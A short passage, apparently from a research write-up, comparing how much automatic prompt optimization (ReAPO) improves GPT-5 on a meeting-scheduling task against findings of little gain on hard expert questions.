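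Even a strong model can gain a lot from prompt optimization on unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-5 in both roles, ReAPO raised the score for scheduling meetings from 44.0% to 85.9%. With the original prompt, GPT-5 had scored below GPT-4.1 Mini, which reached 51.4%. But *Compile as Hypothesis* found no significant gain for frontier reasoning models on difficult expert questions. The prediction by Prasad and colleagues therefore seems to hold best where a model already understands the task or lacks the knowledge to do it. It seems to hold less well where a task depends on a company's own rules, such as those for booking meetings, because even a more capable model can't follow rules it hasn't been given.
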